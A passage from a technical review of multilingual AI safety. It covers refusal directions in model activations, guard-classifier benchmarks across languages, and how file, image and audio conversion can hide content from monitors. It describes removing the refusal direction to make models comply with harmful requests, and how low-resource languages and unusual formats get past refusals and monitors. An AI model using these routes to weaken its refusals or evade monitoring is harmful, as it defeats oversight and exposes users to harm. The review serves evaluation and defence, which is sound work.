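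A two-dimensional example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the average harmful request in English lies at (5, 5) and the average harmless one at (1, 2). Then r = (4, 3), and dividing by its length, 5, gives a refusal direction of (0.8, 0.6). A request at (x, y) therefore has a score of 0.8x + 0.6y along this direction. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 5. The table adds two invented languages, scored along the English direction.

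| | Average harmful request | Average harmless request | Harmful score | Harmless score | Difference, as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 5) | (1, 2) | 7.0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Language A | (2, 4) | (0, 1) | 4.0 | 0.6 | 68% |
| Language B | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4% |

The model answers harmful requests in both languages. In language A, harmful requests still score far above harmless ones but fall below the threshold. Pushing the activations two units along the direction would raise the harmful requests' score to 6.0 and the harmless requests' score to 2.6, and the model would then refuse only the harmful ones. In language B, any push large enough to make the model refuse harmful requests would make it refuse harmless ones too.

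Real requests vary widely around such averages, and a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing because the model lacks an ability, have distinct directions. But adding any of these directions had much the same effect, which may be why a single direction works as well as it does.

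### A shared direction with poorer separation

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 14 languages by translating the English prompts. Removing the English direction while models processed other languages sharply reduced refusals in those languages too. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked just as well, with compliance (the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse) near or above 90% in almost every case. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel. Models therefore seem to use much the same internal signal to refuse in all these languages.

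One step in the method may make the refusal directions look more alike across languages than they are. Before computing each direction, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that did not incline the model to refuse, so each direction comes only from prompts on which refusal already worked in that language.

They trace the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measure separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the points in each group lie close together and far from the other group. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. Harmful requests that the model answered lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones it refused.

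However, the scores do not predict failures language by language. Llama separated the two groups better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a tight cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster is not far from the harmless one. The link between low separation and compliance is clearer in Gemma 2 9B, which had both its lowest separation and its highest compliance in Yoruba.

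Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik, and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

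Compliance rises as separation falls, except for a small reversal between the last two languages. Adding the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Belarusian therefore behaves much like language A in the example, while Bashkir and Tajik are closer to language B. The shared mechanism still has some effect in Bashkir and Tajik, since adding the direction restored about half of the refusals.

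Refusal directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik were of little use for weakening refusals. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%, whereas removing the Bashkir direction left it almost unchanged at 6%. Removing the Bashkir direction did not weaken refusals even in Bashkir, where compliance fell from 88% to 72%. So the universality that Wang and colleagues describe seems to require computing the direction from a language in which the model already refuses fairly reliably.

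The method may explain part of this result. Ivanova used layer 30 for every language, but the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so at about layers 20 to 25. Both languages may have a refusal signal at layers the standard procedure does not use. If the replication also discarded prompts that did not incline the model towards refusal, few Bashkir or Tajik prompts would have remained, and a direction based on so few would be noisy.

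Poor comprehension could produce the same pattern. A model that cannot read Bashkir would represent harmful and harmless requests similarly and refuse neither, and its confused replies would count as compliance. Bad translations would have a similar effect. Ivanova machine-translated the prompts and checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which helps least with Bashkir. The compliance figures therefore do not measure how often models gave useful answers to harmful requests.

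### Recognised harm that falls short of refusal

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) dispute that poor separation is the main cause. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

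They then computed a direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. For each language, they calculated AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 would be guessing). Most languages were above 0.85, and even the weakest were far above chance, including some in which the model rarely refused. But, as with language A, harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource ones, and the researchers had to add more of the direction before refusals peaked.

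AUC and the silhouette score can disagree because the silhouette score depends on distances in every dimension, including many that reflect a request's topic or wording, while AUC only measures whether requests fall in the right order along one direction. Two groups can therefore overlap a good deal in the full space and still be easy to tell apart along the direction that matters for refusal.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests and only 1.0% of harmless ones. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its few refusals had no visible connection with harm. The models also failed at different steps. Aziz and colleagues used a classifier on the activations to pick out harmful requests, then added the direction to those. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests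 that still got answers. In Qwen, it had caught 68% of them, but the model answered even after the direction was added. "Action failures" therefore fairly describes many of Qwen's errors, but not most of those left in Gemma.

The measured size of the gap also depends on how researchers detect refusals. Aziz and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label the replies, while Wang and colleagues translated replies into English and used the guard classifier WildGuard. For Gemma in Yoruba, the refusal rate was 67% with GPT-4o mini and 43% with translation and WildGuard, on what should be largely the same prompts. Aziz and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with human annotators and found that it tended to count too many replies as refusals.

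The AUC figures could also partly reflect differences in topic and style, because the harmful and harmless prompts come from separate collections. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) controlled for this by pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of the same structure and similar length. For example, they paired a request for a letter inciting violence with a request for a letter encouraging peace. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages, sorted the 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training data, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

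Even with matched pairs, simple classifiers trained on the activations could usually detect harm, with an AUC of at least 0.85 in the top three tiers. The third tier includes Turkish, Hindi and Swahili. In some of these languages the models still complied with most harmful requests, because the signal that reached the refusal direction was too weak to cross the threshold for refusal. In the lowest tier the harm signal itself faded, and for Yoruba and Zulu the classifiers did little better than guessing in the later layers. Aziz and colleagues found a usable signal in Yoruba, but they used middle layers and unmatched prompts, both of which may have made harm easier to detect.

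Ifebi and colleagues also classified the failures by step. Most were mixed, meaning the harm signal was present but weakened and the refusal signal was too weak to trigger a refusal. A few in the lowest tier were failures of recognition alone. They found no case in which a strong harm signal failed to trigger a refusal. Explaining the failures as either recognition or action therefore looks too simple, since both signals weaken together in most languages. This evidence is correlational because the researchers did not alter the harm signal to see whether refusals returned.

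Compliance did not follow the tiers exactly. Qwen complied with 96% of harmful requests in Swahili but 75% in Yoruba, which is in a lower tier. Llama complied with 100% in Yoruba, but that figure mostly reflects a lack of refusals. Anyanwu and colleagues found that the model barely understood the language, so one would expect its harm signal to fade.

When Ifebi and colleagues changed a language's script, refusals became much weaker in some languages where they are normally strong, and stronger in some others. The pattern followed the script more closely than the amount of data in the language. The researchers attribute the weaker refusals to a harm signal that disappears before it reaches the refusal step.

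### Disagreement about how much of the signal survives

Oppong and colleagues report far less transfer than either of these studies. They calculated how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts remains in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, which is the quantity in the last column of the invented table:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For language A, this gives (4 × 2 + 3 × 3) / 25 = 68%. In Llama, Swahili retained 27%. The other 11 combinations of model and language were between −7.4% and 8.6%. Six were negative, meaning harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on the English direction.

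Negative values are hard to reconcile with the AUC figures of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Llama and Qwen models of this size in Swahili and Amharic. The choice of layer might explain some of the difference. Oppong and colleagues report results at layer 16 for every model, but Aziz and colleagues found that the direction had its strongest effect on Llama at layer 10. For Qwen, that layer was 15, which is so close to 16 that something else must be involved. The two teams used different prompts, and Aziz and colleagues computed their direction from ten pooled languages instead of English alone. Tokenisation is another possible cause. Models split Amharic words into many small fragments, and Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that this probably distorts their measurements.

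Results from a single fixed layer can be misleading. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) covers three models and eight languages, and reports that signals of harm and harmlessness are almost absent in early layers and concentrated in late ones. Which signal peaks first depends on the model, and Vietnamese is the only language in which the harmless signal peaks first in all three. A low score at one layer may therefore mean that the model lacks the signal or that it forms the signal at another layer.

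The evidence that a main refusal direction transfers between languages is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much it transfers. Ifebi and colleagues looked for up to five refusal directions and found that only the first separated harmful from harmless prompts across languages. The others had little effect outside English or worked in reverse. Even the first gave almost no separation in the lowest-resource tier.

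### Larger models and monitors

All of these multilingual measurements come from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot repeat them on the leading commercial models because they cannot see those models' activations. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but only in English.

Larger models should generally be better at recognising harm, because they understand more languages well. Under the same procedure, Qwen2.5's compliance in Yoruba fell from 74.0% with 7 billion parameters to 61.5% with 14 billion. Factors other than size also matter. Gemma 2 9B refused 70% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B refused only 33%.

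Better comprehension can also make a failure more serious, as the Nigerian Pidgin results suggest. A larger model might understand a request in Bashkir but still fail to refuse it, which would move Bashkir from language B's position to language A's. Wei and colleagues describe this danger, which developers can avoid only if safety training reaches new languages as fast as comprehension does. Judging by recent commercial models, some developers have managed this better than others. GPT-5.1 agents, for example, showed no clear language gap. Grok gave more harmful replies in English than in Bengali, which mismatched generalisation does not explain.

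Many monitors are also language models, and they share the first of the two steps, recognising harm. If a model's internal signal for harm is weaker in Yoruba, a guard classifier built on that model is likely to have the same weakness, unless its own training restores the signal. The second step differs because a monitor returns a label or a score instead of refusing, so it may avoid the failures in which a chat model recognises harm but answers anyway.

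A downward shift in scores could still make a monitor miss more harmful text at a threshold set on English, even if it ranked harmful text above harmless text almost perfectly. An operator can distinguish this from a failure of recognition by measuring AUC alongside recall at the English threshold. High AUC with low recall suggests that a separate threshold for the language would help, whereas low AUC means that no threshold will work well. The studies of refusal do not establish which problem is more common in monitors, because they measured chat models.

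The monitor's ability relative to the policy also matters. Wei and colleagues argue for safety-capability parity, the principle that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a weaker filter cannot flag content it cannot read. Operators often choose a small monitor to save money. If it reads Yoruba poorly and the policy reads it well, the mismatch that Wei and colleagues found between two stages of training reappears between the monitor and the policy. More safety training for the policy will not help the monitor read Yoruba.

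## How guard classifiers perform outside English

Developers make a guard classifier by training a general multilingual model on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Most of these examples are written in English or machine-translated from it.

### Training on translated English

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a guard classifier they built for 17 languages, including Arabic, Czech, Hindi and Thai. They started from WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and chatbot replies with harm labels. Meta's guard classifier Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o assigned harm categories, and a larger Llama model chose the category when the two differed. Translation models then translated the examples into the other languages, and each translation kept the label of its English original. This gave 1.47 million examples. Another 430,000 came from real conversations between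 users and chatbots, which GPT-4o labelled. The classifier takes a prompt and a reply and outputs whether each is harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether the reply is a refusal.

A label copied from an English example to its translation is correct only if the translation preserves the harm. Kumar and colleagues paid speakers of each language to check 50 examples. The average translation quality was 81 out of 100, and the majority verdicts on the English and translated versions almost always matched (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The speakers agreed with one another much less, at 0.46. In these languages, which all have a fairly large amount of text available, uncertainty about what counts as harmful probably causes more label errors than translation does.

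In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) add a step for the guard they developed at Ant Group. A model re-checks each translated example, and they discard any whose harmful intent has changed. This removes threats that are no longer threatening after translation, but it cannot add insults, scams or rumours that never existed in English.

Kumar and colleagues also trained one version of PolyGuard only on translations and another only on real conversations. On PolyGuardPrompts, a test set they made by translating another part of WildGuardMix, the version trained on translations had an F1 of 85 out of 100 and the other had 65. On a separate group of multilingual tests, both scored about 75. The 20-point advantage therefore seems to come from the similarity between the training and test data. Other developers now rely on the same test set. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, uses the gap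 between English and PolyGuardPrompts scores as its main check on how well its guard works in other languages.

### Claimed languages and measured ones

Qwen3Guard lists 119 languages, but far fewer have published scores. On RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic text, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives one average for 30 of the languages instead of separate scores, and the whole benchmark covers well under half of the list. Such an average can hide very low scores in individual languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that WildGuard, a guard trained on English data, averages an F1 of 43.9 on RTP-LX, but scores 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic.

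DuoGuard's developers claim that their guard supports 29 languages, but 81% of their initial data is English and they evaluated the guard in only four languages, all high-resource (Mustafa and Wu, 2026, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*). Developers of some newer guards do test every language they claim to support. *IndicGuard* (2026) evaluates its guard in English and ten Indian languages, and compares one shared model with separate models for each language.

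PolyGuard's results show that even a short list of supported languages can be misleading. PolyGuard caught 46% of the toxic messages in a collection of Thai tweets, although Thai is one of its 17 languages. It caught 65% in a collection in Ukrainian, which is not on the list. The two collections differ in content, so the figures don't prove that PolyGuard works better in Ukrainian than in Thai.

Sabadin and colleagues provide a closer comparison, using hate-speech tests that native speakers wrote or validated. The harmful cases express hate without slurs or open insults. The harmless ones resemble hate on the surface, for example by quoting a hateful remark to reject it. The table shows five of the eleven languages, all of which are on PolyGuard's list.

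| | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Harmless flagged | AUC | PolyGuard: hate missed | Harmless flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.84 | 0.7% | 60.7% | 0.87 |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 0.81 | 4.3% | 63.5% | 0.82 |
| Polish | 18.6% | 31.1% | 0.77 | 2.9% | 63.9% | 0.79 |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 0.59 | 15.9% | 69.0% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 0.54 | 40.0% | 56.7% | 0.54 |

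In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, both guards rank hateful cases above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance. A separate threshold for these languages would therefore only trade missed hate for false alarms. Better training data, or translation into English before classification, might help more. Individual native speakers could usually classify the same cases correctly, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on hateful and harmless cases) of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

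A larger model didn't solve the problem either. The average AUC in the other nine languages rose from 0.65 with the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, to 0.81 with the 8-billion version. In Arabic, the AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

These guards are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, not to detect hate speech, which may lower their scores in every language. Sabadin and colleagues own or advise a company that develops systems for detecting online harm. The tests contain only about 20 sentence templates per language for hate without slurs, so each language's figure is noisy. However, Qwen3Guard 8B's gap of 69 points between its best and worst languages is about three times what chance would produce.

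### Ten African languages

None of those eleven languages is low-resource. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is a broad test in languages that are. It is based on English questions that doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written to probe chatbots on sensitive subjects. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond, taking the country and subject into account. Two other models then wrote a pair of short dialogues, one in which the chatbot follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one of them.

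Abdullahi and colleagues put the rules and dialogues through Google Translate and removed poor translations. This left 2,307 test cases in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. They tested eight guard classifiers and seven general models with everything in English, with only the dialogue translated, and with both the dialogue and the rules translated. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, with the models in each group ordered by their scores in the fully translated condition. The last column gives the change in points from the all-English condition to the fully translated one.

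| Model | All English | Dialogue translated | Dialogue and rules translated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guards with fixed harm categories** | | | | |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 | −20 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 | +3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.70 | 30.32 | 41.84 | −22 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 | −13 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 | −36 |
| **Guards that accept custom rules** | | | | |
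| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 | −19 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.06 | 67.79 | 75.37 | −7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 | −43 |
| **General models** | | | | |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | 98.42 | 83.14 | 80.59 | −18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.51 | 87.62 | 76.50 | −22 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 98.48 | 81.36 | 75.36 | −23 |
| Qwen 3.1 32B | 98.56 | 80.87 | 73.31 | −25 |
| Qwen 3.1 8B | 98.04 | 68.72 | 71.75 | −26 |
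| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.17 | 77.32 | 69.68 | −26 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 94.24 | 80.25 | 64.61 | −30 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, an open model that reads the operator's rules along with the content, was the best guard in every condition. Its score fell about 12 points when the dialogue was in an African language and nearly 7 more when the rules were too. Several general models did about as well, so specialised safety training gave little advantage on this task.

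The 120-billion-parameter version of the same guard did worse in all three conditions. It still scored 81.48 with English rules, so it could follow most of the dialogues, but its score fell by almost 30 points when the rules were in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that safety training tied the larger guard too closely to English patterns. That can explain only part of the drop, because the larger of the ordinary gpt-oss models also scored lower than the smaller one (64.61 versus 75.36). The larger models did better in the Llama and Qwen families, so size alone is a poor basis for choosing a guard for these languages.

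PolyGuard's scores hardly changed between conditions, but they were low in all of them. Each question produced one dialogue that follows the rules and one that breaks them. If the final test set is still roughly balanced between the two, a guard that flagged every dialogue would have a recall of 100%, a precision of about 50% and an F1 of about 67, which is higher than PolyGuard's F1 even in English.

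CultureGuard's F1 of 67.00 in the fully translated condition is almost the same as a classifier would score by flagging everything. Abdullahi and colleagues report that CultureGuard and PolyGuard both missed the largest share of violations in English. CultureGuard missed a smaller share in African languages but still lost 20 points of F1, so its false alarms must have risen sharply.

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard score low in English partly because they use fixed harm categories, whereas UbuntuGuard counts a dialogue as harmful if it breaks a specific rule, for example about health misinformation in Nigeria. Qwen3Guard's fall from 63.70 to 30.32 is more informative about the effect of language, because only the language of the dialogue changed.

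With everything translated, selected models misclassified 24% of the cases in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. But there were only 74 test cases in Luganda and 39 in Nyanja. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the normal error rate is 10%, it takes about 200 cases per language to reliably detect a language with an error rate 10 points higher. They also show that if ten languages were served equally well and tested with 100 cases each, the measured error rates of the best and worst would still differ by about nine points. The ranking of the smaller languages in UbuntuGuard is therefore much less certain than the drop from English.

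### High accuracy with low recall

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be even less informative than F1. Bai and colleagues tested guards on the chatbot replies in PolyGuardPrompts, and their figures imply that about 177 in every 1,000 replies were harmful.

| | Accuracy | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard that never flags anything | 82.3% | 0 of 177 | 0 of 823 |
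| ShieldGemma 9B | 87.7% | 57 of 177 | 3 of 823 |
| SingGuard 8B | 93.7% | 155 of 177 | 41 of 823 |

Google's ShieldGemma classified almost 88% of cases correctly but missed two thirds of the harmful replies. SingGuard was only six percentage points more accurate, but it caught nearly three times as many harmful replies.

A guard that flags too much can still score well when most of the test cases are harmful. On the replies in RTP-LX, GraniteGuardian had the highest F1 of any model, at 97.3. It caught 99.99% of the harmful replies, but about 95% of the replies in that test are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would also score 97.3. The score is almost no evidence of whether GraniteGuardian can recognise harmless text in any language.

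Averages also understate how much the choice between Qwen3Guard's two modes matters in multilingual tests. On RTP-LX prompts, the 8B model caught 35% of harmful prompts in loose mode and 83% in strict mode. The precision figures imply that its false positive rate rose from about 3% to 29%. Bai and colleagues report an F1 of 52 in loose mode, while *OpenGuardrails* reports 85 for the same model, mode and benchmark. An operator would need to know how each team ran the test before relying on either figure.

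For *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory documents and had models write harmful and harmless examples directly in each of 13 language settings, including Arabic, Korean, Turkish and two varieties of French. Some requests break a rule plainly, while others are longer and break it less obviously. The paper reports recall and false positive rates separately, and the table lists them in that order.

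| Guard | Plain requests | Less obvious requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| PolyGuard | 67% / 22% | 21% / 2% | 24% / 17% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% | 44% / 0% |
| BabelGuard 7B | 99% / 6% | 97% / 19% | 49% / 0% |

Qwen3Guard flagged almost none of the less obvious requests, so it raised almost no false alarms but missed 96% of the harmful ones. If one request in 100 were harmful, a guard with those rates would still classify about 99% of requests correctly. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model flagged about 45% of both harmful and harmless content, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart.

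Language is not the main cause of these failures. The figures pool all 13 settings, including English, and many of the rules come from AI regulation and fall outside the categories that PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard learned. Zhao and colleagues gave the relevant rule to gpt-oss-safeguard and to their own guard, BabelGuard, which they had also trained on data from the same process. Human annotators agreed with 82% of the labels, so some apparent errors may be disputable cases. Even so, scores are far lower than on older tests. Qwen3Guard's F1 falls from 0.85 on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts to 0.08 on BabelSafe's less obvious requests, and PolyGuard's falls from 0.89 to 0.34.

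### Translated tests and native ones

Critics of translated benchmarks argue that mistranslations distort tests of guards as well as tests of refusals. In UbuntuGuard, this concern applies more to the rules than to the dialogues. The translated dialogues averaged at least 92 out of 100 on an automatic check in each of the ten languages, but the rules averaged only 43 in Igbo, 49 in Nyanja and 54 in Yoruba. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped every case in which the rules or the dialogue scored 70 or less, which left 98 of the 388 Igbo cases. They also excluded an eleventh language, Tumbuka.

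The researchers set that threshold with help from one native speaker of each of four languages, who each read 20 cases. Some poor translations may therefore remain, especially among the rules. Poor translation is less likely to explain the drop in performance when only the dialogue is in an African language than the further drop when the rules are too.

Mustafa and Wu collect similar problems from other benchmarks. In one, ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers. In another, LinguaSafe, the initial translations had errors in 71% of Bengali cases, which further work by models and people reduced to 12%.

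Translated tests can also make a guard look better than it is, because translated prompts keep English subjects and ways of making a request, and some guards were trained on many similar translations. PolyGuardPrompts consists largely of translated WildGuardMix prompts, so scores on the two sets allow a rough comparison of the same content in different languages. Bai and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard 8B, in strict mode, has an F1 of 89.0 on the English set and 87.8 on the multilingual one. WildGuard drops from 88.7 to 76.9. By this measure, newer guards have almost closed the gap in 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi. The gap can be much larger on other translated tests. On XSafety, PolyGuard's F1 is about 72 in English and 35 in other languages.

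Tests built from local material suggest that the gap is more than a side effect of translation. Sabadin and colleagues found very large differences with cases from native speakers. *Lost in Localization* (2025) presents RabakBench, a test based on online discussions in Singapore. Mustafa and Wu report that WildGuard's F1 on RabakBench is 78.89 in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.32 in Tamil. The commercial service AWS Bedrock Guardrails scores 66.50 in Singlish and 0.06 in Chinese. A shortage of data cannot explain the Chinese score, because Chinese has a huge amount of digital text.

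Native tests also have a weakness, because their cases differ between languages in difficulty as well as wording. Mustafa and Wu cite a shared task on hate speech in Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English. Bodo had the least data, yet the best system scored higher in Bodo (0.85) than in English (0.81). The Bodo cases were easier on average, and the annotators agreed on them more often. Translated tests keep the content roughly constant but distort the language. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) offers a compromise for seven Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers wrote or verified every sample, and each has an English counterpart.

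There are few native tests, mainly because they are expensive to make. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions, and the RTP-LX team paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, eight use only native material and 25 mix native, translated or synthetic data. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that test general abilities.

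Mustafa and Wu also scored each benchmark's design from 0 to 2 on several measures. A second rater gave exactly the same score only 51% of the time, so small differences mean little, but the broader gaps are clearer. Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks make no real allowance for dialect or mixed languages, and only five systematically measure how often harmless content gets blocked. In one of those five, a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability stopped 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries. On a test containing only harmful Bengali prompts, blocking unfamiliar text in this way would have appeared highly effective.

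## What unusual formats change for a monitor

When someone writes to a chatbot in Yoruba, a text-based monitor receives the same words as the chatbot, even if it can interpret few of them. If the person sends a scanned letter or a voice message, other software has to convert it to text before the monitor can read it. An unusual format can therefore keep the harmful part from reaching the monitor at all, which an unfamiliar language can't do. The chatbot may also use different conversion software, or process the image or recording directly, and so work from a fuller version than the monitor does.

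### From the file to the verdict

Suppose an employee sends an AI system a voice message and a PDF report with typed text, a table and a photographed page. This content may go through six stages before a monitor judges it.

| Stage | What happens | What the monitor can lose |
|---|---|---|
| File parsing | Software identifies the file type and opens its parts | Parts that the software does not support, or the whole file |
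| Text extraction | Software collects the characters and puts them in order | The reading order, or the layout that gives a table its meaning |
| Image processing | Text recognition or an image model interprets the pixels | Unclear writing, or meaning that depends on the whole picture |
| Audio processing | Speech recognition produces a transcript | Tone, the speaker's identity and sounds other than speech |
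| Tokenisation | The text becomes a sequence of tokens | Usually no characters, but rare scripts break into fragments that models interpret less well |
| Length limit | The system cuts or divides long inputs | Text beyond the limit, or links between parts that the monitor judges separately |

A monitor's verdict doesn't show whether content was lost before the monitor received it. If text extraction returns an empty page, a guard classifier will probably label it safe, and the operator's records will show the same label as for a harmless document. The operator can tell the two cases apart only if the system also stores the classifier's input.

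A monitor's overall recall is roughly a product:

overall recall = s × r

Here s is the share of harmful cases in which the harmful part survives conversion, and r is the monitor's recall on those cases. Suppose a file goes through four stages, each independently preserving the harmful part 95% of the time, and the monitor catches 90% of the cases in which it survives. Then s = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, and overall recall is about 73%. A test on clean text measures only r. In practice, losses probably cluster, so s could be close to 1 for web pages and close to 0 for a file type the parser does not support.

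Language also affects how much text fits within a guard's input limit. If a guard accepts 8,000 tokens and English needs 1.3 tokens per word, the limit is about 6,200 words. For a language that needs five tokens per word, the limit is only 1,600 words. A long report might therefore fit in English but not in Amharic, because models split Amharic words into many tokens.

Even without conversion errors, the monitor and the policy may receive different inputs. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compared guards by giving text-only ones just the text of each case and giving those that accept images the picture as well. The same gap arises in practice when an operator puts a text-only guard in front of a policy that can process images. If a user sends a photo of a medicine label and asks how much is safe to take, the policy receives the name of the drug, but the guard receives only the question.

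### Guards for images, video, audio and documents

In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 23 models on 24 benchmarks of harmful requests. Twelve of the models, including Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, have only text scores. Eight have scores for images or video but not audio. Only three have audio scores, and two of those are the team's own guards. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100 for five of the models, and a dash marks a missing score.

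| Model | Text | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (loose mode) | 84.2 | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 62.8 | 38.8 | 52.7 | – |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 80.0 | 76.1 | 69.0 | – |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B (general model) | 76.9 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 83.6 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 82.0 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 86.0 |

Llama Guard 4 scores 24 points lower on images than on text. *ProGuard* (2025) also reports a marked drop on images for the Llama Guard family, and attributes it to a lack of explicit categories for image-specific risks. However, the columns in the table come from different benchmarks, so their differences reflect the difficulty of the cases as well as the format. GuardReasoner-Omni scores higher on images than on text, perhaps partly because Zhu and colleagues trained it on data from several of the collections they also used for testing.

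Scores also vary widely within a format, which the averages don't show. Llama Guard 4's scores on video benchmarks range from 8 to 77. Qwen3-Omni scores 0 on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance footage, so it correctly flagged none of the harmful videos. GuardReasoner-Omni 7B scores 100 on a spoken version of AdvBench but only 45 on MuTox, a multilingual collection of toxic speech. The original AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that flagged everything might also score 100.

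A benchmark can include pictures without testing whether a guard can interpret them. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports results on SPA-VL, which pairs images with text. Qwen3Guard 8B, which cannot process images, had an F1 of 77.9, about the same as Llama Guard 4 (77.7) and better than an earlier Llama Guard built for images (73.7). Either the text alone reveals most of the harm in these cases, or the image guards make little use of the pictures. A better test of image coverage would use cases that seem harmless without the picture.

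Some image classifiers also detect only a few kinds of harm. *SafeVision* (2025) lists existing classifiers that each cover two to six categories, including a weapons detector and a violence detector. An operator who relied on a weapons detector would have no protection against a forged document, however accurate the detector was.

Many audio guards classify a transcript, which leaves out the speaker's identity and any sound that isn't speech. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) introduces a test of more than 10,000 clips in 17 languages that includes both kinds of information. In some clips, a cloned voice imitates a public figure, which a text classifier cannot detect if the words are harmless. The paper's guard combines a model that analyses the sound with one that classifies the transcript. The paper reports accuracy about 15% higher than Gemini 3's, with nearly half the delay.

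Kang and colleagues kept only harmful clips that an existing transcript-based filter had missed, so these clips cannot be used to estimate how often transcript-based guards fail in ordinary use. They used machine translation and synthetic speech for the multilingual part, so a guard that does well on it might still perform poorly with a real speaker's accent or a poor telephone line.

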